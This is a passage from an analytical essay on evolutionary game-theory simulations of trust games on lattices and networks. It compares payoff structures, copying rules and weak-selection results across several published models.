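| 4 | 1.13 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

With linear payoffs, the threshold is 7/13 for any number of investors. With four investors and w = 0.2, it is above 1, the highest value g can take, so trust can't advance. The simulations showed the same overall pattern, except that when w was above 1, trust was less common around g = 0.85 than at somewhat lower or higher values. The border calculation does not predict this dip.

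The effect reversed on the scale-free networks. Values of w above 1 made trust harder to sustain, and more so when a larger share of each group invested. Values below 1 also reduced trust, but only a little.

Lim and Masuda explain this with two linked hubs, one TR and one NB, whose other neighbours all play the same strategy as their hub. With linear payoffs, the TR hub earns about g from each of its TR neighbours, so with 30 of them and g = 0.8 it earns roughly 24. The NB hub gets nothing from its NB neighbours and earns less than 1. If the hubs are very large, the TR hub earns more at any positive g.

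But the NB hub is also a member of the large group around the TR hub. When w is above 1, that group's investments become so valuable that they outweigh everything else. In a group of 32 with 20 investors, all of them trusting, the investments are worth 20 in the linear case and more than a million at w = 2. The NB hub can take its share of that without investing or returning anything. For very large hubs, with s for the share of each hub's group that invests, the TR hub then earns more only if

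$$g > \frac{w}{2\,[s+(1-s)w]}$$

At w = 2 this threshold is 0.56 if a fifth of the group invests and 0.83 if four fifths do. On the lattice a group never has more than four investors. Their investments are worth 15 at w = 2, compared with 4 at w = 1, so no single group can dominate a player's earnings as much. Part of the contrast between the networks therefore comes from letting value grow exponentially with group size. At w = 2, 20 investments are worth about a million times as much as one, and few real projects gain value that fast as more people invest.

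Scale-free networks help trust when payoffs are linear. Lim and Masuda's players receive no endowment, so an NB hub surrounded by NB players earns nothing, and a richer trusting hub can displace it. This explanation is sounder than the one for Kumar and colleagues' simulations, where repeated endowments probably kept hubs rich whatever they did.

### Starting with trustworthy hubs

Because hubs influence many other players, Lim and Masuda tested what happens when the hubs start with a particular strategy. They gave one strategy to the best-connected quarter of the players and distributed the other three strategies at random among the rest, so each strategy still had a quarter of the population. In these runs, three fifths of each group were investors.

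Starting with TR hubs considerably increased the final share of TR players over a wide range of g and w. More surprisingly, starting with NR hubs, who return money but do not invest, had a similar effect, increasing the final share of TR players but not of NR players. At low g and w, it worked better than starting with TR hubs. A random mixture of TR and NR hubs worked better than either alone.

Lim and Masuda do not explain why NR hubs help. A plausible reason is that half of the trustees betray early in a run, so a trusting hub loses money to them, while an NR hub avoids this loss because it does not invest. The NR hub still rewards neighbours who trust it as a trustee, and the TR players among them may earn enough for others, including the hub, to copy them.

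This approach is attractive for policy because it requires only one intervention. Someone would have to persuade the best-connected players to be trustworthy at the start, but would not have to monitor or pay them afterwards. However, those players make up a quarter of the population, which is a lot of people to persuade, and the result comes from networks on which players add up their earnings over all their groups.

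### Whether returning money creates wealth or only moves it

In the classic trust game, only the trustor's choice affects the players' combined wealth. Abbass and colleagues wanted a dilemma in which the trustee's choice affects it too, so they changed the payoffs.

In Lim and Masuda's game, once the trustor has trusted, the trustee's choice alone determines whether the total payoff rises. It rises by 2g if the trustee honours trust and stays the same after betrayal, because the trustee gains the 1 that the trustor loses. The table compares this with a classic game that offers the trustor the same deal, showing how payoffs change relative to no trust when the trustor sends 1.

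| | Classic game, u = 3, r = 0.6 | Lim and Masuda's game, g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee returns | Trustor +0.8, trustee +1.2 | Trustor +0.8, trustee +0.8 |
| Trustee betrays | Trustor −1, trustee +3 | Trustor −1, trustee +1 |
| Combined gain if the trustee returns | 2 | 1.6 |
| Combined gain if the trustee betrays | 2 | 0 |
| Cost to the trustee of returning | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Benefit to the trustor of the return | 1.8 | 1.8 |

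The trustor risks 1 to gain 0.8 in both games, so trusting is equally attractive in both if the share of trustworthy trustees is the same. But a trustee gives up nine times as much by being trustworthy in the classic game as in the other.

The classic game is like lending money to someone whose business triples it before they decide whether to pay you back. Lim and Masuda's game is more like buying from a stranger. The buyer pays 1 for goods that are worth 1.8 to the buyer and cost the seller 0.2 to supply, so an honest sale leaves each better off by 0.8. A seller who keeps the money and sends nothing gains 1, but the buyer loses 1, so there is no overall gain.

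The difference affects what players gain from clustering. Suppose that two players with the same strategy play each other twice and swap roles in between:

| Strategy of both players | Classic game, u = 3, r = 0.6 | Lim and Masuda's game, g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| TR | 2 each | 1.6 each |
| TB | 2 each | 0 each |
| NR or NB | 0 each | 0 each |

In the classic game, a cluster of TR players earns no more than a cluster of TB players, so spatial reciprocity can favour trusting over not trusting, but it can't directly favour returning over betraying. In Lim and Masuda's game, however, betrayal lowers a cluster's payoff.

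The contest between TR and NB also changes, from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game. In the classic game, an NB player who plays a TR player in both roles earns 3, more than the 2 that two TR players each earn together. In Lim and Masuda's game, the NB player earns only 1, less than the 1.6 that two TR players each earn together. Each strategy therefore beats the other among players who already use it, so a network can help by letting TR players form a local majority. Without TB and NR players, TR would win even in a well-mixed population at g = 0.8 if it started with more than 62.5% of the population.

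A game is more favourable to trustworthiness when the trustors gain more for each unit the trustee gives up by returning. This ratio is 1 in the classic game, whatever the values of x, u and r. It is (1 + g)/(1 − g) in Lim and Masuda's game, or about 3.4 at g = 0.55 and 9 at g = 0.8. In the three-strategy game it is 1/t, or about 9, 3 and 1.5 at the three temptations that Chica and colleagues tested. Trust failed under most combinations of network and copying rule when the ratio was 1.5, the value closest to the classic game's.

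The group results don't contradict those of Kumar and colleagues, because trustees in the group games face a much easier choice. They also don't show that playing in groups helps, because no simulation described so far compares groups with pairs at the same payoffs.

However, trust can survive even when returns create no wealth. On the chessboard of Wang and colleagues, returning money only transfers it, and trust still survives for some values of r. But at u = 3 and r = 0.6, the classic game in the tables above, trust dies out on the chessboard too.

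In Lim and Masuda's model, unlike that of Kumar and colleagues, players compare payoffs averaged over all the ways of drawing the roles, so nobody earns more just by being the trustor more often. This difference could also matter. Running Lim and Masuda's lattice model with the classic payoffs for u = 3 and r = 0.6, and changing nothing else, would show how much of their result depends on returns that create wealth. If trust still spread, the cause would have to be either the averaging of payoffs or the play in groups.

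## What a cluster of trusting players earns at its edge

Kumar and colleagues suggest that trust fails on lattices because the trust game is asymmetric. In their model, however, every player takes both roles, and adding up a player's earnings from the two removes most of the asymmetry. This leaves a donation game in which the benefit is only three times the cost. Cooperation also does badly on a square lattice at that ratio, so the multiplier of 3 alone could explain why trust fails.

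### Adding up the two roles

Suppose that two players meet twice, once in each role, and measure each payoff against that of a player who keeps its endowment and receives nothing. A trusting player gives up x, and its partner receives ux. If the partner is trustworthy, urx goes back to the trusting player. For TR and NB, this gives:

| Own strategy | Partner is TR | Partner is NB |
|---|---|---|
| TR | ux − x | −x |
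| NB | ux | 0 |

This is the donation game with a benefit of ux and a cost of x. The return r drops out because two TR players return the same amount to each other, and no money is returned between a TR player and an NB player. The NB player keeps what it gets and sends nothing for the TR player to return. Replacing TR with TB leaves every entry unchanged.

Between TR and TB, both of whom trust, only the returns matter:

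| Own strategy | Partner is TR | Partner is TB |
|---|---|---|
| TR | ux − x | ux − x − urx |
| TB | ux − x + urx | ux − x |

A player who returns money gives up urx, and its partner gains urx. This is also a donation game, but the benefit equals the cost, so returning money doesn't increase the players' combined payoff.

Every other pair of strategies reduces to a donation game in the same way, because each trusting player adds (u − 1)x to the pair's combined payoff, while returns only transfer money between the two players.

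| Pair, with the more generous strategy first | Cost of generosity | Benefit to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| TR and NB | x | ux |
| TB and NB | x | ux |
| TR and TB | urx | urx |
| TR and NR | x − urx | ux − urx |
| TB and NR | x − urx | ux − urx |
| NR and NB | 0 | 0 |

NR and NB players earn the same when nobody trusts. Trusting an NR player brings a net gain once r is above 1/u, so trusting players can spread easily through an area of NR players. When they face NB players, however, they gain nothing from each other's trustworthiness.

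The benefit-to-cost ratio of trust against NB is u, whatever the investment x and the return r. All 400 combinations of x and r that Kumar and colleagues tried therefore have the same ratio, 3.

### Straight borders and corners

Suppose NB players surround a large cluster of TR players on a square lattice, with u = 3. If all players play each neighbour once in each role, each player receives four endowments.

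A TR player on a straight border has three TR neighbours and one NB neighbour, and earns 4 + 5x in total. The NB player opposite has one TR neighbour and earns 4 + 3x. The NB player will tend to copy the TR player, so the cluster advances.

At a corner of the cluster, a TR player has only two TR neighbours and earns 4 + 2x. The NB players beside it still earn 4 + 3x, so the corner erodes. Small clusters are vulnerable because corner players make up all of a two-by-two block and four of the nine players in a three-by-three block.

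The same comparison works for any u, and for any network on which everyone has k neighbours. If a trusting player has a trusting neighbours and the NB player it faces has d, the trusting player earns more when

$$(a-d)\,u > k$$

On the square lattice, straight borders therefore advance if u is above 2, and corners hold if u is above 4. (When a TR player has one more trusting neighbour than the NB player opposite, the condition is u > k, which is the familiar b/c > k.) On a triangular lattice, a TR player on a straight border has four trusting neighbours and the NB player opposite has two. On a hexagonal lattice the numbers are two and one. The border advances on either lattice only if u is above 3, so at u = 3 even a straight border gives trust no advantage on two of the three lattices that Kumar and colleagues used.

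On the square lattice it does, but the border does not stay straight. Players change strategy one at a time, so an advance begins with a single TR player sticking out into the NB area. This player has only one trusting neighbour and earns 4 − x. The NB players on either side of it now have two trusting neighbours each, so they now earn 4 + 6x, more than the 4 + 5x of the TR players behind them.

| Position of the trusting player | Its trusting neighbours | Trusting neighbours of the NB player it faces | Trusting player earns more if |
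|---|---|---|---|
| On a straight border | 3 | 1 | u > 2 |
| At a corner | 2 | 1 | u > 4 |
| On a border, next to a player who sticks out | 3 | 2 | u > 4 |
| At the end of a half-finished row, facing along the row | 2 | 2 | never |
| Sticking out alone, facing outwards | 1 | 1 | never |

Shrinking the cluster has the opposite effect. When a corner player switches to NB, it exploits its two trusting neighbours and earns 4 + 6x, while each of those neighbours becomes a corner player and earns 4 + 2x.

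Even above u = 4, the last trusting player in a half-finished row always earns 4x less than the NB player next to it. That NB player may copy the TR player behind it, which extends the row, but the last trusting player may just as well copy the NB player, which shortens it. The thresholds of 2 and 4 are therefore a guide to which shapes can hold, but not to whether a cluster will survive. Survival also depends on how often each shape occurs, and noise in copying roughens the border further.

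### Betrayal from the inside

A TR cluster also has to withstand betrayal, and no value of the multiplier u helps it do so. Where everyone trusts, a TR player on the square lattice earns 4 + 4(u − 1)x, minus urx for every TB neighbour. A TB player earns the same base amount, plus urx for every TR neighbour. When a TR player and a TB player are adjacent, each has at least one neighbour of the other kind, so the TB player earns more whatever the shape of the border. On a straight border with u = 3, the gap is 6rx.

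Random roles add noise to all these comparisons. In the simulations of Kumar and colleagues, a player plays four games and draws its role at random in each, so its average total is half the total above. If the player meets each neighbour once, the chances of copying at u = 3, x = 1, r = 0.5 and K = 0.1 are as follows.

| Who compares itself with whom | Chance that it copies |
|---|---|
| NB player with a TR player, straight border | 75% |
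| NB player with a TR player at a corner | 38% |
| NB player with a TB player, straight border | 63% |
| TR player with a TB player, straight border | 69% |
| TR player with a lone TB player inside the cluster | 98% |

Without luck in the roles players draw, the first figure would be above 99.9%. The TR player at the border earns 4.5 whichever roles it draws, but the NB player opposite may earn from 1 to 6. One time in four the NB player earns more, and then the TR player might switch instead.

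A lone betrayer inside the cluster hardly depends on luck, because it earns at least 6 and its TR neighbours earn at most 6. Betrayal therefore starts to spread inside a cluster more reliably than trust spreads at its edge, but it slows once most of the betrayers' neighbours are also betrayers.

A cluster that has turned from TR to TB earns as much as before on average, and does as well against NB players at a straight border, except that its members depend more on luck. Each TB player sends money to its neighbours, gets none of it back, and earns its income from the money they send. The model counts this as trust, but it is closer to an exchange of gifts, since nobody in the cluster honours that trust.

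If a larger u allowed clusters to survive, we should therefore expect it to preserve trust but not trustworthiness. Raising u increases the benefit of trusting relative to its cost, but it multiplies the cost and benefit of returning by the same factor. At a very small r, returning costs so little that trustworthiness might decline slowly, but selection would still act against it.

Lim and Capraro (2021), in *A Synergy of Institutional Incentives and Networked Structures in Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, show how much depends on this. (Valerio Capraro is also one of the three researchers behind the negative result.) They analysed the same four strategies on large random networks where everyone has k neighbours, but with returns that create value. A trustee who returns money there gives up 1 − g, and the trustor gains 1 + g. Without any punishment, a population of TR players can resist betrayal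 if k is below (3g − 1)/(1 − g), which is the same as

$$\frac{1+g}{1-g} > k+2$$

This is the donation-game condition for players who may also keep their own strategy, applied to returning. At g = 0.8 the ratio is 9, so TR is stable with up to six neighbours. In the classic game the ratio is always 1, so no network of this kind could satisfy the condition.

### The multiplier as a rival explanation

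The donation game on a square lattice is a better guide than border arithmetic to how large u would have to be. Perc and Wang (2010), in *Heterogeneous aspirations promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game*, simulated it with the Fermi rule, K = 0.1 and payoffs summed over four neighbours. Cooperators died out once c/(b − c) rose above 0.022, so they needed a benefit at least about 46 times the cost to survive, close to the limit Hauert and Szabó found.

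At u = 3 and x = 1, the average payoffs of TR and NB players in Kumar and colleagues' trust model are the same as those in Perc and Wang's game with c/(b − c) = 0.5, apart from a constant that everyone receives. Both models also use the same noise and four games per player. This ratio is more than 20 times the limit, so cooperation fails in a plain prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs. That game is close to the control that the trust study lacked.

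Perc and Wang also raised the limit to c/(b − c) = 0.31 by having about half of the players strongly prefer to copy their richest neighbours, while the others picked a neighbour at random. Even then, cooperation survived only if the benefit was at least about 4.2 times the cost, so u = 3 would still have been too low.

The limit in the trust game may differ from both 46 and 4.2. It depends on the noise, and cooperators on the square lattice tolerated the highest cost at a K of about 0.38, well above 0.1. The random roles add more noise, which could help or hurt trust. The trust game also has two more strategies, and TB players can spread at the expense of TR players while the cluster is still competing with NB players at its edge.

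Still, the comparison weakens the case for asymmetry, which rests on the success of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on networks. Much of the work on cooperation uses a weak version of the dilemma, in which a cooperator who meets a defector earns no less than a defector would. Szolnoki and colleagues used payoffs of this kind on scale-free networks. In the donation game, a cooperator who meets a defector loses c. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) compares the two versions on the same kind of network and reports that cooperation was "greatly inhibited" in the donation game, surviving only in a limited range of benefits. Trust against NB belongs with the donation game rather than the weak dilemma.

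One could test the multiplier by raising u on the original square lattice. Lowering x at the same time would be sensible, because a larger u also increases all payoff differences relative to K. Setting x = 2/(u − 1) would keep the average gain from mutual trust at its present level, so x would be 0.5 at u = 5 and about 0.04 at u = 46. If trust then survived, asymmetry could not have prevented it at u = 3. A TB majority would confirm that the larger multiplier had not made players more trustworthy.

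### Copying both traits at once

The multiplier cannot be the full explanation either, because trust survives at u = 3 on the chessboard of Wang and colleagues, where r lies between about 1/3 and 4/9. They object that bundling the two strategies is unnatural, but bundling also changes which comparisons a trusting player has to win.

On the chessboard, a trustor compares itself only with other trustors, and a cautious trustor always earns 1. When everyone takes both roles, a trusting player has to earn more than an NB player, who keeps its endowment and also profits from being trusted. Splitting the totals at a cluster's edge by role shows the difference. The figures use u = 3, x = 1 and r = 0.4, with each neighbour played once in each role.

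| Position | Player | Earned as trustor | Earned as trustee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight border | TR | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9 |
| Straight border | NB | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Corner | TR | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Corner | NB | 4 | 3 | 7 |

At the corner, the TR player does better than the NB player as a trustee, because it has two trusting neighbours and the NB player has one. But its losses as a trustor outweigh this advantage, so its total payoff is lower. If players copy whole strategies, the TR player tends to switch to NB, giving up trustworthiness even though it did better as a trustee.

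If players copied each role separately, based on earnings in that role, trustworthiness would tend to spread outwards from the corner for any r below 1/2. Trust would still be at a disadvantage there, but each NB neighbour that became trustworthy would add 1.2 to the corner player's earnings as a trustor. With two such neighbours, the corner player would earn 4.8 as a trustor, more than a cautious trustor's 4, and trust could then spread too. This is the two-step invasion seen on the chessboard, and bundling the roles prevents its first step.

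At a straight border, however, bundling helps trust. The TR player there earns 3.6 by trusting, less than the 4 it would get by not trusting, but its income as a trustee more than covers the loss. An NB player who copies it adopts both traits, including the unprofitable trust. If players copied the traits separately, trust could spread there only after the fourth neighbour had become trustworthy.

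Bundling also lets trust persist without trustworthiness. TB players who trust each other also earn money as trustees, so their losses as trustors need not discourage trust. Separate trustors have no such income. A trusting trustor with x = 1 earns nothing when surrounded by betrayers, and it soon copies a cautious trustor. We should therefore expect a high multiplier to leave mostly TB players on a lattice where everyone has both roles, while on the chessboard trust and trustworthiness can last only together.

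This arithmetic does not show how much the bundling matters in practice, because the chessboard also differs from the original lattice in other ways. Letting players on the original lattice copy trust and trustworthiness separately would isolate the effect, but only if they compared their earnings in each role. If they compared total earnings, an NB player at the corner would still have no reason to copy trustworthiness.

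### Larger multipliers in other models

Nobody seems to have published a lattice simulation in which imitating players take both roles and u is above 3. The nearest study, *Decoding trust* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), tests multipliers from 2 to 5 with the same four strategies, but its players learn from their own experience instead of imitating others. Each player keeps a running score for each possible action, updates it after each round, and usually chooses the action with the higher score. The scores for trusting and for returning are separate, so the two traits are not linked.

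Most of these simulations involved only two players, who met repeatedly. At u = 3, x = 1 and r = 0.5, where trust dies out on the lattices of Kumar and colleagues, both players trusted and returned more than 60% of the time if they learned slowly and gave future rewards enough weight. A larger u widened the range of r where this happened. The lower limit was close to r = 1/u, as on the chessboard. The upper limit stayed near r = 0.8 whatever the value of u, far above the 4/9 at which trust ends on the chessboard for u = 3.

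This happens because the players remember the previous round. A trustor learns to stop sending money to a partner who has just betrayed it, and the partner learns that betrayal ends the payments. Zheng and colleagues also placed 50 players in a ring, each with two neighbours, and about 70% of the choices ended up both trusting and trustworthy. But these players could trust one neighbour while refusing the other. Zheng and colleagues conclude that trust forms within each pair independently of everyone else, without needing a cluster of trusting players around it. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a later version on a lattice, but that one adds reputation. Repeated dealings with the same partner can evidently sustain trust at multipliers from 2 to 5, but nobody has tested whether imitation on a lattice can do so above 3 when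 everyone takes both roles.

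## What changes when selection is weak or players experiment

Kumar and colleagues let players change strategy only by imitation, and in nearly all their runs payoffs strongly influenced who copied whom. Mathematical studies of the trust game usually assume instead that selection is weak, so payoffs have only a small influence on copying, and that players occasionally adopt a random strategy. Modellers call these random changes mutation, though among people they are closer to experimenting. Under these assumptions selection can favour trust even where everyone meets everyone, but this is a much weaker result than trust surviving.

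### Two meanings of "favoured"

Mutation keeps bringing back lost strategies, so the population's make-up never stops changing, but over a long enough time each strategy has a steady average share. With four strategies, each would average a quarter if payoffs made no difference. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, say that selection favours a strategy if its average share is above this neutral level.

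When selection is very weak, all strategies have nearly the same average share, so a strategy can count as favoured by a tiny margin, for example with an average of 25.1%. The simulations of Kumar and colleagues instead show whether a strategy is still present at the end of a run. A strategy favoured under weak selection can still die out in such a run. Trust can also survive at a share far below the neutral half, as it did in the high-noise run where about 10% of the players still trusted.

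The first test is easiest to use when mutation is rare. Each mutant strategy then dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so the average shares depend only on how easily each strategy replaces each of the others. McAvoy and Wakeley (2020) warn in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* that more frequent mutation can change how strongly selection favours a trait, and even whether selection favours it at all.

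### The structure coefficient

Tarnita (2015), in *Fairness and Trust in Structured Populations*, applied the first test to trust. Each player has an investment x and a return r, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and takes both roles equally often. A mutant draws both values at random. A player with x₁ and r₁ who meets one with x₂ and r₂ earns, over the two roles,

$$1 - x_1 + u r_2 x_1 + u(1-r_1)x_2$$

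The effect of the network comes down to one number, the structure coefficient σ. Take two strategies, A and B, and write π_AB for what A earns against B. Under weak selection, A is more common than B on average if

$$\sigma\,\pi_{AA} + \pi_{AB} > \pi_{BA} + \sigma\,\pi_{BB}$$

In a large well-mixed population, σ is 1. It can be higher on a network because neighbours tend to share a strategy, so the payoff a strategy earns against itself matters more. Nowak and colleagues explain that σ can depend on the network, the updating rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs.

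Tarnita averaged this comparison over all the strategies that a player could face. Her condition for selection to favour a strategy with investment x and return r simplifies to

$$[\sigma(u-1)-1]\left(x-\tfrac12\right) > u\left(r-\tfrac12\right)$$

If we plot all the strategies in a square, with x along one side and r along the other, the favoured ones lie on one side of a straight line through the centre. Any such line cuts the square in half, so selection favours exactly half of all strategies on every network and in a well-mixed population. A higher σ rotates the line and so changes which half is favoured.

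In the classic game, with u = 3, selection in a well-mixed population favours players who invest everything as long as they return less than two thirds. This includes x = 1 and r = 0.5, the setting in which trust disappeared within about 40 steps in the simulations. If σ is 2, selection favours all players who invest everything unless they also return everything. Players who invest nothing are no longer favoured, even if they would return very little. Tarnita concludes that structure selects for more strategies that are both trusting and trustworthy, and for fewer that would return money but don't trust.

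For any given investment, a strategy that returns less is more common than one that returns more, whatever σ is. In the condition, σ multiplies only the term with x, because two players with the same strategy earn the same total however much they return to each other. Structure can therefore raise the average investment, but the average return stays below a half.

The most common strategy of all never returns anything. It invests everything once u reaches 1 + 1/σ, and nothing below that.

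| Population | Updating rule | σ | Full trust without return is most common from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | Any of those discussed here | 1 | u = 2 |
| Square lattice | Death-birth | 5/3 | u = 1.6 |
| Three neighbours each | Death-birth | 2 | u = 1.5 |
| Cycle (two neighbours each) | Death-birth | 3 | u = 4/3 |
| Any regular lattice | Fermi rule | 1 | u = 2 |

The classic game's value, u = 3, is above every threshold in the table. At this value, the most common strategy is full trust without any return, with or without a network.

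The death-birth values come from the formula σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1), which Nowak and colleagues give for large networks where everyone has k neighbours and mutation is rare. They had no formula for random or scale-free networks, but simulations suggested that the average degree can replace k if degrees don't vary too much. For the random graph of Kumar and colleagues, that would give a σ of only about 1.2. A star with one central player has σ = 1, so very unequal degrees can remove the benefit.

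The last row of the table matters most for the simulations. Under weak selection, the Fermi rule is a form of pairwise comparison, in which a player compares its payoff with one neighbour's. The known equations for pairwise comparison on regular networks give σ = 1, the same as in a well-mixed population. The benefit Tarnita found from structure therefore depends on players choosing among several neighbours at once, which they don't do in the trust simulations on lattices or on the chessboard.

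Trustworthiness can prevail in Tarnita's model if trustors sometimes know a trustee's reputation and, when they do, send money only if they would get back more than they sent. The most common strategy can then be to invest everything and return slightly more than the break-even share, 1/u. At u = 1.5, this requires trustors to know the reputation in at least 40% of games if everyone has three neighbours, and in at least 38% on a cycle. Structure and reputation reinforce each other, but reputation has the larger effect here.

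### The same test with only four strategies

Tarnita's players compete with others who return anything from nothing to everything, so a player who returns half looks fairly selfish by comparison. In the simulations of Kumar and colleagues, players return either half or nothing, so a player who returns half is as generous as the model allows.

We can apply Tarnita's condition to TR, TB, NR and NB alone, with x and r fixed. Selection then favours TR if

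$$\sigma(u-1) > u+1$$

The return r drops out because TR's gains against NR players when r is high exactly offset its losses to TB players. Under death-birth updating, the condition becomes u > k, which is the familiar b/c > k rule with u as the benefit-to-cost ratio. With u = 3, TR players would need fewer than three neighbours each.

For r = 0.5 and u = 3, the average shares compare with their neutral levels as follows.

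| Population | TR | TB | NR | NB | Trust in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed, or a lattice with the Fermi rule | below | above | below | above | below half |
| Square lattice, death-birth | below | above | below | above | above half |
| Hexagonal lattice, death-birth | equal | above | below | equal | above half |
| Cycle, death-birth | above | above | below | below | above half |

Under Kumar and colleagues' updating rule and strategies, weak selection therefore works against trust at r = 0.5 too. Much of the apparent conflict with Tarnita's result comes from differences in the strategies the models allow.

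Some of the conflict remains. With the Fermi rule, trust as a whole averages more than half once r is above 2/3, but only because TB players gain more than TR players lose. TR averages less than a quarter at every return. Kumar and colleagues found no trust on lattices at those returns either. Trustworthiness averages less than half in every row of the table, and would for any σ and any r above 0.

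### Networks where players can change role

Studies that assume weak selection do not always find that networks help trust. *Evolution of trust in structured populations* (Wang, 2023) analysed a two-player version of the three-strategy game. An investor who meets a trustworthy trustee pays 1 and gets R back, and the trustee also earns R. An untrustworthy trustee keeps somewhat more than R and returns nothing. Two investors who meet earn nothing, and so do two trustees.

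Wang worked out which mixtures of strategies are stable in a model without mutation, both in well-mixed populations and on networks where everyone has k neighbours. The main example has R = 1.8, a payoff of 2 for betrayal, and k = 4. A trustee gives up only 0.2 by being trustworthy, and the investor gains 1.8 from it, so these payoffs favour trust far more than those of the classic game.

If there are no untrustworthy trustees, investors and trustworthy trustees settle into a balance:

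| Population | Investors in the balance | Trustworthy share of trustees above which investors can spread again |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 31% | 56% |
| Network, death-birth | 27% | 65% |
| Network, imitation | 23% | 74% |
| Network, pairwise comparison | 12% | 89% |

(Under imitation, a player chooses among its neighbours' strategies and its own. Updating in which players first reproduce and then replace a neighbour gives the same results as pairwise comparison.)

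The total payoff is highest when investors make up half of the population, so every network in the table does worse than a well-mixed population. Wang explains that networks bring players of the same kind together, but players earn a payoff only when an investor meets a trustee. The effect is stronger when players have fewer neighbours. With k = 3 and pairwise comparison, Wang's formula predicts that investors disappear at R = 1.8 even when every trustee is trustworthy.

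This result reflects the design of the three-strategy game more than it reflects trust in general. Neighbours with the same strategy are useless to each other only because that game makes the role part of the strategy. When everyone takes both roles, two TR players do well together, and clustering helps them.

Untrustworthy trustees destroy the balance in all four cases. As in the group game, the investors die out, leaving a mixture of trustworthy and untrustworthy trustees who earn nothing.

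Many such mixtures are possible, and the last column of the table shows where they stop being stable. If 60% of the remaining trustees are trustworthy, a few new investors would spread in a well-mixed population but die out on any of the networks. The wider stable range on networks therefore makes it harder for trust to recover. Wang counts this range as support for trustworthiness, since mixtures with more trustworthy trustees can last, but they last because investors can't return to them.

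### When a network can replace fines

Lim and Capraro report the weak-selection result most favourable to trust. In their game, returning money creates wealth, and trustor and trustee each gain g if the trustee honours trust. Players update by imitation. If g is above 2/3, a population of TR players is stable without punishment when k is small enough.

They then added an institution that fines a trustee p for each betrayal. In a well-mixed population the fine has to be above 1 − g, which is what a trustee gains by betraying. On a network, unless g is low, it only has to be above

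$$\frac{k(1-g)-3g+1}{k+2}$$

At g = 0.6 the network alone is not enough. The fine would have to be above 0.4 in a well-mixed population, but only above 0.27 if each player has ten neighbours and above 0.13 if each has four. In Lim and Capraro's example with ten neighbours, everyone pays a tax as large as the fine, so the population is best off with the smallest fine that works.

Networks can also make fines less effective. If g is low and players have few neighbours, TR can fail even with a fine that would be enough in a well-mixed population. At g = 0.1 and k = 3, for example, the fine has to exceed 1.07 instead of 0.9, because NB players can invade more easily on the network. Lim and Capraro call this interference, and they found it over a narrower range of settings than the cases where networks and fines help each other.

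To see how this would work in the classic game, it helps to write the main threshold differently. If returning money costs the trustee c and brings the trustor b, the fine has to be above

$$c - \frac{b}{k+2}$$

The network replaces a part of the fine equal to b/(k + 2). In Lim and Capraro's game, b can be many times c, so the network can replace the whole fine. In the classic game, b and c both equal urx, so the network replaces only 1/(k + 2) of the fine. With x = 1, u = 3 and r = 0.5, a trustee gains 1.5 by betraying, and the fine would have to exceed 1.5 in a well-mixed population and 1.25 on a square lattice. A lattice could therefore somewhat reduce the fine needed in the classic game, but trustworthiness would still require a substantial one.

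### Why trust can do well on average and still die out

Suppose that mutation is rare, the population is well-mixed and ur is above 1, so that trusting a trustworthy trustee pays. Whichever strategy everyone holds, some mutant can replace it:

1. If everyone is TR, a TB or an NB player earns more and tends to take over.
2. If everyone is TB, an NB player earns more, because it no longer loses money as a trustor.
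3. If everyone is NB, an NR player earns exactly the same, so it can take over only by luck.
4. If everyone is NR, a TR or a TB player earns more, and trust is back.

Under weak selection, each of these changes is almost as likely as its reverse, so the population spends about a quarter of its time in each state. Trust is present about half the time, and whether it counts as favoured depends on small differences. Even TR, which loses to two of the other three strategies, is present nearly a quarter of the time.

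Under strong selection, the population completes the first two steps quickly and then gets stuck at the third. In a population of 500 NB players, a single NR player takes over only once in 500 attempts. The fourth step happens quickly, and so does the loss of trust after it. A rough calculation suggests that trust would be present about 1% of the time or less. Without mutation, as in the simulations of Kumar and colleagues, the fourth step can't happen.

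Lim and Capraro give the same explanation for how TR can take over from any starting point when the fine is high enough. A population without trust drifts between NR and NB until enough players are trustworthy for a small disturbance to start the spread of trust. In their model the population stays at TR once it gets there, whereas in the classic game without fines it moves on to TB or NB.

Mutation alone would therefore probably not bring much trust to a well-mixed population, because selection would also have to be very weak. Tarnita's results hold when selection strength is far below 1/N, where N is the population size. For the Fermi rule, selection strength is roughly 1/K, where K is the noise, so with 500 players K would have to be far above 500. Kumar and colleagues tried values of K only up to 100.

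On networks, weaker selection can also hurt trust. On the chessboard of Wang and colleagues, trust died out when the investment was small relative to the noise, because trusting players survive only if others reliably copy the better earner. Tarnita mentions a similar case from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. She found that structure has little or no effect on the most common strategy under weak selection, but in earlier simulations with strong selection, structure could promote fair offers. Weak selection, she writes, "can often obscure effects that are essential to the overall dynamics".

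Lim and Masuda studied a group game in which everyone takes both roles. They weakened selection by raising the noise from K = 0.1 to K = 10 and, in separate runs, let players adopt a random strategy in 1% of updates. Neither change altered the results qualitatively, and the contrast between the square lattice and the scale-free networks remained. The range of settings in which TR did well narrowed as K rose to 10 and then widened again at even higher noise, especially on the lattice. One likely reason is that moderate noise weakens the advantage of clusters, while extreme noise leaves every strategy close to the one-quarter share it would have without selection.

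In that game returning money creates wealth, so TR players have an advantage in clusters that doesn't depend on mutation or weak selection. In the classic game they have no such advantage over TB players. Experimenting players could bring trust back to a lattice, but they would not stop betrayal from spreading through each new cluster.

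## Whether trust differs from other games played on networks

Kumar and colleagues write that networks favour cooperation, fairness and, in some cases, honesty, but not trust, probably because the trust game is asymmetric. The results for the other games are more mixed than this suggests. On a square lattice, under the copying rule that Kumar and colleagues use, cooperation survives only if the temptation to defect is very small, and in another symmetric game a lattice often reduces cooperation. Fairness and honesty can do better on networks, even though the games that measure them are as asymmetric as the trust game.

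### How narrow the range for cooperation is

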